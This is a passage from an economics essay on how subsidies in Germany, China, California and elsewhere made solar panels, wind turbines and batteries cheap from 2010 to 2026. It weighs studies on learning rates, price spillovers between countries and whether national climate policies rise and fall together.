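A country gains more directly from going first if it can export the technology. Suppose the panels also produce electricity worth 6 to each country that installs them. The country that did the research could then charge the other nine up to 7 each for panels that cost 1 to make. At that price, its profit of 54 would cover the 50 it had spent. This fits the laboratory results, in which more players joined the coalition when members kept the gains.

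But the pioneer's export profit lasts only while its rivals can't make the same panels. If another country's firms start selling their own for 2, the pioneer loses most of that profit, while buyers get the low price that catalytic cooperation depends on. Heal and Kunreuther credit both European subsidies and new Chinese factories with bringing down the cost of solar power. In 2011, when they wrote, China exported almost 95 per cent of the panels it made, many of them to Germany, which had over 40 per cent of the world's installed capacity.

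## How solar, wind and batteries became cheap, and who paid

Electricity from a new solar plant cost roughly $400 per megawatt-hour in 2010 and $44 in 2025. These are levelised costs, the average cost per unit of electricity over a plant's lifetime, including construction. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the annual survey of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), reports smaller falls for wind. Battery pack prices fell even further, according to *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher), which draws on the yearly price survey of the research company BloombergNEF.

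| | 2010 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, per MWh | about $400 | $44 | 89% |
| Onshore wind power, per MWh | $114 | $33 | 71% |
| Offshore wind power, per MWh | about $210 | $78 | 63% |
| Battery packs, per kWh | $1,474 | $108 | 93% |

The figures allow for inflation. For each technology, somebody bought it at the old prices, or at much higher ones before 2010.

### The buyers of expensive solar panels

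Engineers at Bell Labs in the United States built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. For years the main customers were satellite builders, who would pay high prices for a power source that needed no fuel. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government funded research into cheaper cells and bought panels in batches to give manufacturers practice, but it cut the programme back in the early 1980s.

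Japan, which imports nearly all its fuel, kept developing solar power. Its electronics companies put small solar cells in pocket calculators, and in 1994 the government began to subsidise panels on household roofs. It paid about half the cost at first and lowered the subsidy as prices fell.

Germany then created a much larger market. From 2000, German law required grid companies to buy solar power at a guaranteed price, or feed-in tariff, for twenty years and let them pass the cost on to electricity customers. Spain offered a similar deal. Gerarden, Reguant and Xu (2025), in *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector*, put the two countries' solar tariffs at up to 40 to 60 cents per kilowatt-hour, far above the wholesale price. At 50 cents, rooftop panels that produced 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year earned their owner $500.

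Because the tariffs ran for so long, German customers kept paying the old prices long after panels became cheap. A household that installed panels in 2006 could still collect its original tariff in 2025, when a new German solar plant produced power for about 6.5 cents. In 2021 Germany spent €35 billion on renewable subsidies of all kinds, about 0.9 per cent of its national income.

Until the early 2000s, manufacturers in Japan, Europe and the United States made most of the world's solar panels. Chinese companies overtook them over the next decade, and by 2023 China had about 80 per cent of the world's capacity for assembling panels. For wafers, the thin slices of silicon that become cells, its share was over 95 per cent. China's own installations grew rapidly only after 2012, so until then its factories depended on exports. Gerarden and colleagues mention that low labour costs, public infrastructure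 and targeted industrial policy at home also helped the factories.

### Wind turbines and batteries

Denmark, another fuel importer, began subsidising wind turbines in the late 1970s, and many of the first buyers were farmers and local cooperatives. In the early 1980s, generous tax credits in California brought Danish manufacturers thousands of orders. Germany and Spain became centres of turbine manufacturing before 2000. Gerarden and colleagues find that European manufacturers benefited from demand at home, long relationships with wind-farm developers and high transport costs, which kept foreign competitors out.

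Wind received much less support per unit of electricity than solar, and needed less, because it was closer to competing with fossil fuels from the start. Most EU countries paid around 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for wind, a fifth of what some paid for solar. The United States introduced a tax credit of 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1992 and raised it with inflation.

The early customers for lithium-ion batteries bought them for reasons unrelated to the climate. Sony began selling them for camcorders in 1991, and makers of laptops and mobile phones soon adopted them. These buyers wanted light batteries and needed only small ones. At the 2010 price of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour, a 5-watt-hour phone battery would cost about $7, while a 60-kilowatt-hour electric car battery would cost about $88,000.

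Consumer electronics therefore supported the battery industry while electric cars were still impractical. In Hale's terms, phone makers had an unusually high private benefit, so no government had to persuade them. Governments became more important once carmakers needed batteries thousands of times larger. Norway exempted electric cars from its heavy purchase taxes, the United States offered buyers a tax credit of up to $7,500, and China subsidised both cars and buses. By 2025, the average electric-car pack cost $99 per kilowatt-hour, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). At that price, the 60-kilowatt-hour battery costs about $5,900. Packs for stationary storage, which power companies use to keep solar electricity for the evening, cost $70 per kilowatt-hour.

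### Working out a learning rate

Between 2004 and 2019, the price of solar panels fell by 91 per cent while the world's installed capacity grew 173-fold. Growing 173-fold takes about 7.4 doublings. If each doubling multiplied the price by the same factor *f*, then:

*f*^7.4 = 0.09, so *f* = 0.09^(1/7.4) ≈ 0.72

That is a learning rate of about 28 per cent.

Most published estimates that go back to the 1970s put the learning rate lower, at between 20 and 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, 7.4 doublings would have cut the price by 81 per cent, and panels in 2019 would have cost twice as much as they did.

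Much of the difference comes from the choice of years. Panel prices barely moved between 2004 and 2008, although capacity roughly quadrupled, so a curve fitted to those four years would give a learning rate close to zero. If the price was flat for those two doublings of capacity, the whole 91 per cent fall came in the remaining 5.4 doublings, which gives a learning rate of about 36 per cent for 2008 to 2019. The rate for the full fifteen years is 28 per cent.

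Panel prices stayed flat in those years because manufacturers ran short of purified silicon. Demand from Germany and Spain had outgrown the supply, and the price of silicon rose from tens of dollars a kilogram to several hundred. Manufacturers then built new silicon plants, and the silicon price collapsed after 2008. So around 2006, Germany's subsidies were probably keeping panels expensive for everybody else. A country that judged the policy by its effect on prices at that point would have concluded that it had failed.

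Estimated learning rates also vary by region. Dardour and colleagues estimate a worldwide learning rate of 34 per cent for the total cost of installing a solar plant, which includes labour and grid connection as well as panels. Their regional estimates range from 15 per cent in Brazil to 49 per cent in Europe, with China at 22 per cent.

Europe's high figure is weak evidence that Europeans learned fastest. If costs fall by 80 per cent everywhere because panels trade on a world market, a region that already had many panels and doubles its capacity only three times will show a learning rate of about 42 per cent. With the same fall in costs, a region that starts from almost nothing and doubles its capacity ten times will show about 15 per cent. Europe had a clear head start in 2010, while China had hardly any solar plants. If the regional estimates compare each region's costs with its own capacity,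 they partly measure how much each region gained from production elsewhere.

### Why prices fell

More production can lower the price, but a lower price also leads people to buy more. IRENA's model includes both effects, using a learning rate for the first and a price elasticity for the second. The elasticity for solar worldwide is 1.34, which means that a 1 per cent fall in cost goes with a 1.34 per cent rise in annual installations. Both effects make a graph of price against capacity slope down, so the slope alone can't separate them. If silicon became cheaper for some unrelated reason, for example, installations would rise and the graph would slope down even if manufacturers had learned nothing from producing more.

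Levelised costs also depend on interest rates. Almost all the cost of a solar plant comes at the beginning, so most owners borrow. A plant at the 2025 world average costs $667 per kilowatt to build and produces about 1,400 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt. If the owner pays for it over 25 years at an interest rate of 3 per cent after inflation, the electricity costs $27 per megawatt-hour before maintenance. At 10 per cent it costs $52. Dardour and colleagues find real financing costs of around 3 per cent in the United States and Australia and above 10 per cent in the riskiest economies, so solar power from identical panels can cost much more in one country than in another.

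Interest rates help explain why solar power stopped getting cheaper. In 2025, installed costs fell by around 6 per cent, but the levelised cost stayed at $44 because capital became more expensive and new plants produced slightly less for their size. According to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), the levelised cost of solar had already risen by 0.6 per cent in 2024, and that of onshore wind by 3 per cent, even though the installed cost of both fell by more than 10 per cent.

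### The glut in solar panels

Solar panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. The world's solar capacity roughly doubled over the same period, so a learning rate of 20 to 30 per cent for each doubling accounts for less than half of the fall. Prices were unusually high in 2022 because silicon was scarce again. Dardour and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a huge expansion of Chinese factories, which left manufacturers competing for sales on very thin margins.

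The losses continued into 2026. *Top Chinese PV players’ combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that leading Chinese solar companies expected to lose a combined total of more than 10 billion yuan, or about $1.4 billion, in the first half of the year. The losses extended from silicon and wafers to finished panels and glass. When a company sells below cost, its shareholders and lenders in effect subsidise the buyer. Chinese investors, like German electricity customers, therefore helped pay for cheap solar power.

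A price rise of roughly 5 or 6 per cent would have ended the losses. If the companies sold 250 gigawatts of panels in those six months, about half of what the world installed in 2025, they lost about half a US cent per watt on panels selling for around 10 cents per watt. Buyers would not welcome such an increase, but it would undo very little of the fall in prices since 2010. Manufacturers would also want to make a profit, and some of the weaker ones may close.

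China's government is now trying to shrink the industry. In April 2026 it also ended an export tax rebate that had made some solar products cheaper for foreign buyers. Worldwide investment in clean-technology factories more than halved between 2023 and the end of 2025. Dardour and colleagues expect these changes, along with more expensive materials, to raise installed costs in 2026.

Forecasters also expected the world to install less solar capacity in 2026 than in 2025, after many years of growth. China had just replaced guaranteed prices for solar power with market prices, and the United States was ending its tax incentives earlier than planned. When annual installations fall, cumulative production still grows and costs can keep following the learning curve down, but the next doubling takes longer. The world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, including 511 added that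 year. At that pace the next doubling would take nearly five years, whereas capacity doubled about every two years between 2004 and 2019. Even with the same learning rate, costs would now fall more slowly than they did then.

IRENA projects that the installed cost of solar will fall from $667 per kilowatt in 2025 to $407 in 2030. At a learning rate of 34 per cent, learning alone could achieve that if the world installed an average of about 610 gigawatts a year, a fifth more than in 2025. At 20 per cent, it would take more than 1,700 gigawatts a year. Whether the forecast looks reasonable or far-fetched therefore depends on the learning rate, which is a good reason to be careful about estimating that rate from years that include a glut.

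### Batteries in 2026

Batteries were also in oversupply, and part of that glut reversed in 2026. The price of storage packs fell by 45 per cent in 2025, when Chinese factories produced an estimated 557 gigawatt-hours of storage cells, more than double what the world installed. McKerracher, BloombergNEF's head of clean transport research, argued that squeezed profits could not fully explain that year's fall in the average price of all packs, because margins dipped only slightly. Manufacturers had also become more efficient and moved towards lithium iron phosphate, a chemistry that needs no nickel or cobalt.

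BloombergNEF's December 2026 survey found that the average price of a battery pack had risen by 5 per cent to $117 per kilowatt-hour, although BloombergNEF had expected another fall in 2026. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up* that this was only the second annual rise since the survey's first figures, for 2010. The first, in 2022, followed a jump in raw material prices. In the 2026 survey, the price of storage packs rose by 23 per cent to $89, while the price of electric car packs rose by only 2 per cent to $104.

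EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111. The figure published a year earlier was $108, but each edition of the survey restates past prices in current dollars to adjust for inflation. Comparing $117 with $108 therefore gives a rise of 8 per cent instead of 5. After inflation, packs in 2026 were still 92 per cent cheaper than in 2010.

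Prices rose because unexpectedly strong demand for storage in China left lithium iron phosphate cells in short supply, materials became more expensive, and taxes rose. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that China cut its tax rebate on battery exports from 9 to 6 per cent in April 2026 and will abolish it in January 2027. In September 2026 China introduced a 2 per cent consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries, which will double a year later.

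Battery pack prices diverged between regions. According to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), they rose by 16 per cent in North America, to $145 per kWh, because of tariffs and the cost of building factories there. In Europe they fell by 4 per cent to $130, as suppliers competed and buyers could still get cheap Chinese batteries. Packs in China cost $88. Buyers in the United States may therefore benefit little from price cuts that Chinese manufacturers have already made.

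BloombergNEF expects the average to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its battery research, told Kothari that shifts in policy or in supply and demand can move prices in the short run but usually don't change the trend over five or ten years. That seems right for batteries so far. 陆 quotes an executive at the Chinese company Envision as saying that the price of lithium carbonate, an important raw material, had already dropped from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to around 80,000. But battery prices rose in 2026 while the world was making more batteries than ever, so cumulative production is a poor guide to the price in any single year.

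### Why wind learned differently from solar

Solar power became cheaper almost entirely because plants became cheaper to build. Their installed cost fell by 88 per cent between 2010 and 2025, nearly as much as the levelised cost. The installed cost of onshore wind fell by 59 per cent, from $2,381 to $976 per kilowatt. New wind farms also produced more electricity for their capacity. Their average capacity factor, which is a plant's output as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year, rose from 27 to 36 per cent.

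Cheaper construction and higher output explain nearly all of the fall in the cost of wind power. Building a wind farm in 2025 cost 41 per cent of what it had in 2010, and each kilowatt of capacity produced a third more electricity. Together these changes would bring the levelised cost down to 31 per cent of its 2010 level (0.41 × 3/4). The actual figure was 29 per cent, and cheaper maintenance contracts probably account for some of the difference. IRENA's learning rate for onshore wind, 25 per cent, covers only installed cost, not the gain in output.

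Wind turbines now produce more electricity because they are bigger. Longer blades sweep a larger area, and taller towers reach stronger winds. The Danish turbines that California bought in the early 1980s were typically rated at around 55 kilowatts. The average turbine installed in China in 2025 was rated at 7,000 kilowatts and had a rotor 200 metres across.

Solar manufacturers improved by making the same small object repeatedly. Roughly a billion panels were installed in 2025, at about 500 watts each, compared with about 25,000 onshore wind turbines, at 6 megawatts each. A panel factory can adjust one step in its process and soon see the effect on thousands of panels, whereas a turbine maker has to design a larger machine, build it and wait to see how it lasts. Wind farms also need roads, foundations and cranes, which vary from site to site.

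Size also affects trade. Panels fit into shipping containers, so a cheaper panel from one factory soon lowers prices in most of the world. Turbine blades and towers are hard to move, so manufacturers tend to make them near the wind farm. Gerarden and colleagues find that international trade in solar products has been about ten times as large as trade in wind products. European companies still make most of the turbines installed in Europe, and Chinese companies make almost all of those installed in China.

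The world average exaggerates how much cheaper wind power became for most countries, because China built three-quarters of the world's new onshore wind capacity in 2025 and its low costs dominate the average. Between 2015 and 2025, the average installed cost of onshore wind fell by 51 per cent both worldwide and in China, but by 29 per cent in Europe and 25 per cent in the United States and India.

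Chinese wind turbines sell abroad for roughly double their price in China, which is still less than most Western turbines cost. Dardour and colleagues add that European lenders and insurers are wary of the turbines because they know little about their durability. Excluding China raises the average cost of onshore wind power in 2025 from $33 to $51 per megawatt-hour, or 55 per cent, and that of solar power from $44 to $55, or about 25 per cent.

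## Did early subsidies lower costs for other countries?

Germany subsidised solar panels and their price fell, but it might have fallen anyway, for instance if Chinese factories had found other customers. The effect of German subsidies on a buyer in India is the difference between what that buyer paid and what they would have paid without the subsidies. Economists estimate this by comparing places that introduced subsidies with similar places that didn't, or by modelling the industry with and without the subsidies. Most of this research is about solar panels.

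### A world without subsidies for buyers

Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, modelled competition among 15 manufacturers that together held about 70 per cent of the world market for conventional solar panels and sold in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world. The data cover 2010 to 2015, a period over which the average panel price fell by 75 per cent.

Gerarden infers manufacturers' costs from their sales. If two firms sell equivalent panels at the same price, the model assigns lower costs to the one that sells more. Firms whose panels turned more of the incoming sunlight into electricity tended to have larger market shares, so Gerarden concludes that efficiency lowers costs. This is plausible because a more efficient panel needs less material for each watt. Firms improved their panels' efficiency a little less than once a year, which suggests that each improvement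 was expensive, at about $109 million. A firm can recover that money more easily if it expects to sell many panels, so a subsidy for buyers can lead manufacturers to innovate.

Gerarden then removes the subsidies. If production costs had fallen as quickly without them, people would have bought 51 per cent fewer panels. But with fewer customers, manufacturers would have invested less in cutting costs. Allowing for this, people would have bought 78 per cent fewer panels, and the price would have fallen only about a third as far. A panel that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $75 in 2015 instead of $25.

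To measure the benefit to other countries, Gerarden removes only Germany's subsidies and lets production costs rise, but holds demand in every market at its actual level. Some panels were sold only because German subsidies had made them cheaper to produce, and 86 per cent of those panels were sold in other countries. This is the most direct evidence for the spillover on which Hale's theory depends, but the percentage does not show how large the effect was.

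The estimated size of the effect depends on a bold assumption. Efficiency improvements explain only 3 to 32 per cent of the fall in production costs. To reach the figure of 78 per cent, Gerarden assumes that subsidies caused the same share of the other cost reductions as of the efficiency improvements, and calls the result "somewhat speculative". Taking innovation into account more than doubles the estimated benefits of subsidies under this assumption, but raises them by only 4 per cent if subsidies affected efficiency alone.

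The cautious estimate is probably too low. Larger factories also lowered costs, and manufacturers would have had less reason to build them without subsidised customers. Companies built the plants that ended the silicon shortage of the 2000s partly in response to German and Spanish demand. But manufacturers also received help from Chinese local governments, and Gerarden's experiment leaves that help in place.

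### Comparing Chinese cities

In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) studied that help by searching a database of Chinese laws. They found 78 solar subsidy policies in 43 of the country's 358 cities, starting in 2007. Of these, 61 paid for installing panels and 27 supported production, with some doing both. Twelve of the production policies also rewarded innovation. Hefei, for example, covered 12 per cent of the cost of a new production line, while Guilin gave firms 10,000 yuan for setting up a certified research centre. The researchers then tracked 1,718 solar manufacturers from 2004 to 2020.

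A city might subsidise solar power because its solar firms are about to grow, so faster growth afterwards doesn't prove that the subsidy worked. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues address this problem with a method called synthetic difference-in-differences.

Suppose solar firms in one city file 10 patents a year before the city introduces a subsidy and 30 a year afterwards. Patenting was rising across China, so some of those 20 extra patents would have come anyway. Difference-in-differences subtracts the rise in cities without subsidies. If solar firms in those cities went from 2 patents a year to 8, the estimated effect of the subsidy drops from 20 extra patents a year to 14.

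But the average Chinese city is a poor comparison, because even in 2019 solar firms filed patents in only 82 of the 358 cities. The synthetic version is therefore a weighted average that gives most weight to cities where patenting grew in step with the subsidised city's before the subsidy began. If patenting in this weighted average rose from 7 to 15, the estimated effect is 12. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues call the comparison cities "doppelgangers" in a 2026 summary of their work.

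The researchers find that subsidies raised patenting by 64 per cent, from 13.1 to 21.5 patents a year in the average city. The number of firms, their revenue and their exports also rose, and the effects were still visible 13 years later. Chinese patents are easy to obtain, so the researchers also weighted each one by how often later patents cited it, and found similar results.

The method can't rule out that a city introduced its subsidy just as something else was about to help its solar firms. For the earliest subsidies, comparison cities can be chosen using only the three previous years.

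Production subsidies had large effects, but installation subsidies had no clear effect on patenting in the cities that paid them. This need not contradict Gerarden's finding that subsidies for buyers lead manufacturers to innovate. When a city such as Beijing pays people to install panels, factories in many other cities get orders, including the comparison cities. If patenting rises equally everywhere, comparing cities can't detect the increase, and benefits that reach everybody are the kind that matters most for catalytic cooperation.

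Installation subsidies reduced local air pollution, so the cities that paid for them benefited directly while also contributing to a shared benefit. Hale uses the term "joint goods" for this combination of private and shared benefits.

The comparison can also exaggerate the effect of a subsidy. If a subsidised factory takes orders from a factory in a comparison city, the gap between the cities widens even though China as a whole makes no more panels. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues therefore built a national model in which firms in different cities compete with and learn from one another. In the model, the price of solar equipment falls by 50 per cent between 2006 and 2020 with the subsidies and by 25 per cent without them. The researchers conclude that the subsidies explain half of the fall, although elsewhere in the paper they put the share at almost two-fifths.

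In the model, the price of panels falls by 50 per cent, and Chinese local subsidies explain half of that fall. The actual price fell by 91 per cent between 2004 and 2019, so the model leaves out much of what made panels cheap, and it is hard to say how much the subsidies lowered the actual price. At that rate, a panel that cost $100 in 2004 would have cost $9 in 2019. If the subsidies explain half of that fall, the panel would have cost about $55 without them. But in the model, the subsidies lower the final price by a third, from 75 to 50 per cent of its original level. If they also lowered the actual price by a third, the panel would have cost only $13.50 without them.

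The lower figure is based on the assumption that the improvements left out of the model would have happened anyway. If the subsidies also led to some of those improvements, the price without subsidies would have been higher than $13.50, but the study doesn't establish that it would have been close to $55.

### Learning on Californian roofs

A household that buys solar panels also pays somebody to design the system, obtain permits and install it. In the United States, the installers' share of the total price rose from about 40 per cent in 2006 to over 80 per cent in 2016, as panels became cheaper. If installers learn from experience, subsidies might lower this part of the price too.

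In *Learning-by-Doing in Solar Photovoltaic Installations*, Bollinger and Gillingham (2023) analyzed data on all solar installations in California between 2002 and 2012. They found that learning-by-doing lowered costs by only about 12 cents per watt, or $600 for a 5-kilowatt system, and that installers learned little from one another.

In *A Policy by Any Other Name*, Bradt (2024) uses data on home installations between 2008 and 2013 and finds that learning saved $1.12 per watt, more than nine times the previous estimate. The average price of a system fell from $8.63 to $3.55 per watt over those years, so learning would explain between a fifth and a quarter of the fall. Bradt also finds that an installer learned almost as much from a competitor's job as from its own.

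The two studies cover different years, and only Bradt's model allows installers to enter or leave the market. Neither study directly measures what installers spend on labour and permits, so the researchers estimate those costs by subtracting hardware costs and estimated profit from the price. If competition reduced installers' profits, a careless researcher could mistake the drop for learning. The gap between 12 cents and $1.12 is a reason to be wary of any single estimate of learning, including those for panels.

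Even with Bradt's larger estimate, California's main subsidy programme, which had a budget of $2.2 billion, raised adoption by only 4 per cent. This is far below Gerarden's figures, but Bradt removes only one state programme and doesn't consider whether Californian demand made panels cheaper for everybody.

Knowledge also passed more easily between installers who worked in the same area. Bradt suggests that workers may have changed employers, or firms may have copied what they saw on nearby roofs. Households in other countries can import cheaper panels, but they probably gain little from Californian installers' experience, such as their familiarity with local permits.

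### The price of going it alone

In *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, Helveston, He and Davidson (2022) estimate how much countries gained by sharing a world market for solar panels. They fitted a learning curve to panel prices in China, Germany and the United States, adjusting for the price of silicon. They then recalculated prices as if each country had gradually withdrawn from that market over ten years, until only its own new installations lowered its prices.

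| | Learning rate | 2020 price, shared market | 2020 price, separate markets | Saving from sharing, 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | $250 per kW | $387 per kW | $36 billion |
| Germany | 20% | $357 per kW | $652 per kW | $7 billion |
| United States | 26% | $424 per kW | $877 per kW | $24 billion |

Separation would have more than doubled the American price. It would have raised the Chinese price by 54 per cent, the smallest increase of the three, but China still saved the most money because it installed so many panels. So China, which made most of the world's panels, also gained from other countries' purchases.

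These figures are less useful as evidence that cumulative installations lower prices, because Helveston and colleagues assume that they do. If something else caused part of the fall, prices might also have fallen in a separate American market. The calculation also assumes that each country would have installed as many panels at the higher prices.

Helveston and colleagues point out two further problems with the estimated savings. Some of the fall in Chinese costs may have come from building very large factories. If American and German firms could have built equally large ones, the estimate is too high. But the calculation also leaves out the high cost of replacing an entire supply chain at home, which lowers the estimate.

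If the three countries had begun to separate their markets in 2020, panels in 2030 would cost only 20 to 25 per cent more than with a shared market. Trade barriers put up in 2006 would have done much more damage. Barriers put up in 2020 could slow further progress, but all three countries would keep what the world had already learned.

### Subsidising power or subsidising factories

A government can pay people to use solar power, as Germany did, or pay firms to make the equipment, as many Chinese cities did. *Green Industrial Policy in a Globalized Economy* (Hong, 2025) uses a model of world trade to compare the two approaches. Its example is the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which did both. In the model, clean power receives a 20 per cent subsidy and manufacturers of solar and wind equipment receive 30 per cent. "Welfare" in the table means people's real income adjusted for climate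 damage.

| Policy | World emissions to 2100 | World welfare | US welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| US subsidy for clean power | −0.16% | +0.03% | −0.04% |
| US subsidy for equipment makers | −0.27% | about 0 | +0.08% |
| Both | −0.63% | +0.03% | +0.05% |
| Both, in the US, China and the EU | −2.97% | +0.14% | +0.33% |

The United States imported about 83 per cent of its solar equipment in 2021. When it subsidises clean power, much of the money goes to foreign manufacturers, which sell more and learn more. The United States loses a little, even counting the benefit to the climate, while the rest of the world gains. A subsidy for equipment makers moves production and learning from foreign manufacturers to the United States.

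Subsidies for power share more of the economic gains with other countries than subsidies for equipment factories do, but this ranking changes for later adopters that only want to buy panels. In Hong's model, the power subsidy slightly raises the world price of equipment because American buyers compete for it, which slows the switch to clean energy elsewhere. The equipment subsidy increases supply and lowers the world price. Countries that import their equipment gain from both policies, but more from the equipment subsidy.

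Gerarden finds that subsidies for buyers lower prices abroad, but Hong finds that they raise prices. Gerarden assumes that a manufacturer can always make another panel at the same cost, so extra demand affects the price only by encouraging innovation. In Hong's model, extra demand can also raise prices by making equipment scarcer. In the 2000s, subsidised demand first helped cause the silicon shortage and then encouraged the new plants that ended it, so the effect on other countries depended partly on when they bought.

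Hong also estimates that the price of a country's solar equipment falls by 17 per cent each time its own cumulative production doubles. He finds no clear sign that countries learn from one another's production, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule this out. Even without such learning, buyers who can import Chinese panels can benefit from what Chinese factories learn. When Hong assumes that knowledge crosses borders freely, the American gain from the equipment subsidy shrinks, but the power subsidy still leaves the United States worse off.

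The simulation assumes that the subsidies last until 2031. The United States has since decided to end its tax incentives early, so the table compares two kinds of policy and is not a forecast.

### How much of the fall was due to policy

Gerarden's bolder estimate is that buyers' subsidies caused about two-thirds of the fall in panel prices between 2010 and 2015. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in their model to Chinese local subsidies. The two estimates are compatible even though they add up to more than the whole fall, because the same price drop can depend on both kinds of subsidy. Suppose a factory opens only if it has both a grant from a Chinese city and customers in Germany. Researchers could attribute the whole effect to the grant in one study and to the customers in another, because removing either one would stop the factory from opening.

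Neither study removes all the subsidies at once. Gerarden's data also begin in 2010, after some of the most expensive purchases. Few of those purchases would have happened without a subsidy. If early purchases lower the price most, as the learning curve implies, Gerarden's study leaves out some of the subsidies that mattered most.

Subsidies in some countries therefore probably made panels substantially cheaper in others. Policy may well have caused most of the fall, but the evidence isn't strong enough to give a percentage. In Gerarden's cautious estimate, subsidies encouraged innovation only slightly, and the Chinese figure comes from a model that reproduces only part of the actual fall.

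### Whether the early movers lost by it

Germany probably paid more than it got back. Helveston and colleagues estimate that it saved $7 billion over thirteen years by sharing a world market, but it spent €35 billion on renewable subsidies of all kinds in 2021 alone. The comparison is rough, because those subsidies also bought wind power, cleaner air and lower fuel imports. None of these studies calculates Germany's full gain or loss, but most of the extra adoption from German-induced innovation took place in other countries, and Chinese manufacturers ended up with most of the market. In Hong's model, the United States loses by subsidising clean power and importing the equipment, and Germany's position is similar.

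California's subsidies may have done better. Bollinger and Gillingham find that learning alone can't justify them, but that the combined gains to customers and the environment exceeded their cost. Some of the environmental gains went to people outside California.

China has the strongest case for having profited from its own subsidies. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or $3.24 after counting the reduction in climate damage. They think a policy focused on innovation would have returned $5.24 per dollar, even without counting the climate benefit.

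The $1.65 figure is generous because it counts the energy industry's added revenue as a benefit. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues reason that the industry spends most of this money on Chinese workers and materials. But if those workers would otherwise have worked in another industry, China loses what they would have produced there. The data also end in 2020, before the glut that left leading Chinese solar companies with heavy losses.

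If Chinese cities had spent their whole budget on production subsidies, each dollar would have returned $1.69, compared with $1.04 if they had spent it all on installation. Production subsidies did better mainly because Chinese firms could sell the panels abroad. In the early years, many of the buyers were Europeans whose governments, including Germany's, subsidised their purchases, so China's return depended partly on those governments' spending.

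Some of it also came at the expense of manufacturers elsewhere. ITIF (2020), an American technology-policy think tank, argues that China's expansion put many innovative foreign solar firms out of business, and that patenting and research spending relative to sales dropped sharply. In preliminary work, Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, also find that Chinese competition had a negative effect on firms' patenting. Helveston and colleagues are less sure that Chinese policy was to blame, because firms in many industries stop experimenting with new designs once one becomes dominant, and compete to make it cheaply instead. If a better kind of solar cell disappeared as a result, later adopters lost something too, but nobody knows how much.

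Whether subsidizing first is a sacrifice therefore seems to depend on who makes the equipment. Germany created much of the early demand but lost most of the manufacturing. China has the best claim to have profited, but its cities began their subsidies seven years after Germany's feed-in tariffs started, when there were already foreign customers to supply.

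## Do countries do more when others do more?

Cheaper panels support Hale's theory only if governments respond to them. If countries' efforts are strategic substitutes, as in Harstad's windmill example, each country should do less when others do more, but if early action makes later action more attractive, each should do more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested these predictions against 35 years of climate policy and found that countries' efforts tend to rise and fall together.

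### Laws and policies since 1990

Melnick counted the climate laws and official policies that 199 countries and the European Union adopted each year from 1990 to 2024, including those on adaptation and research. He tested whether a country adopts more of them in the year after other countries have adopted many. The analysis compares each country with itself in other years and allows for a steady trend in each. On average, a country has a 34 per cent chance of adopting at least one law or policy in a given year. That chance rises by about 19 percentage points when the number adopted elsewhere doubles the year before.

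A country can pass many weak laws, so Melnick also used two indices that measure how strict policies are. The OECD's Environmental Policy Stringency index scores 40 countries from 0 to 6, up to 2020. The Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework scores 49 countries and the EU from 0 to 10, up to 2023. When the average score of other countries rises by one point, a country's own score rises the next year by 0.86 points on the first index and 0.84 on the second.

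The relationship is positive on all four measures, but its size depends heavily on what else the analysis takes into account.

| Measure of policy | Main estimate | With more controls | With a curved worldwide trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of laws (logarithm) | 0.329 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| Any law adopted | 0.278 | 0.078 | 0.099 |
| OECD index, 0 to 6 | 0.864 | 0.147 | −0.005 |
| Second index, 0 to 10 | 0.839 | 0.110 | 0.625 |

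The relationship for the number of laws disappears after controlling for a country's income, growth, population, type of government and own policy the year before. The figures for the indices are smaller partly because controlling for last year's score leaves only the response within a single year. The last column replaces each country's straight-line trend with a single worldwide trend that can curve, and the OECD index then shows no relationship.

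These results are fragile because, in any given year, the measure of what other countries did the year before is nearly the same for France as for Japan. Melnick has 7,000 observations of countries' laws but only about 35 years of world lawmaking to compare them with. Anything else that affected most countries in those years, such as a climate summit or a fall in solar panel prices, could produce the same pattern.

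Shared causes can even hide free riding. Suppose each of two countries makes an effort equal to its motive for acting minus half the other's effort. If both have a motive of 3, both make an effort of 2. If a run of heatwaves raises both motives to 6, both efforts rise to 4, even though each country would do less if the other did more. Melnick therefore presents the results as correlations, not causal effects.

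Rowan's study of conditional cooperation is less exposed to this problem because it looks at each country's closest political partners, meaning those that belong to many of the same international organisations. Countries whose partners had made strong pledges under the Paris Agreement went on to strengthen their own at the Glasgow summit of 2021. Partners differ from country to country, so a worldwide trend can't explain the whole pattern. But similar countries tend to join the same organisations, and they may have strengthened their pledges for similar reasons.

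*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* also relies on pledges, and reports that other countries together pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 times the reductions the United States did, with the highest figure for mid-century. These ratios are large partly because the United States produced only about 13 per cent of the world's emissions in 2016. If every country had pledged the same percentage cut from 2016 levels, the ratio would have been 6.7. At 2.5, the others pledged proportionally much less than the United States did. The ratio also doesn't show what they would have pledged if the United States had pledged nothing.

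### Two American elections

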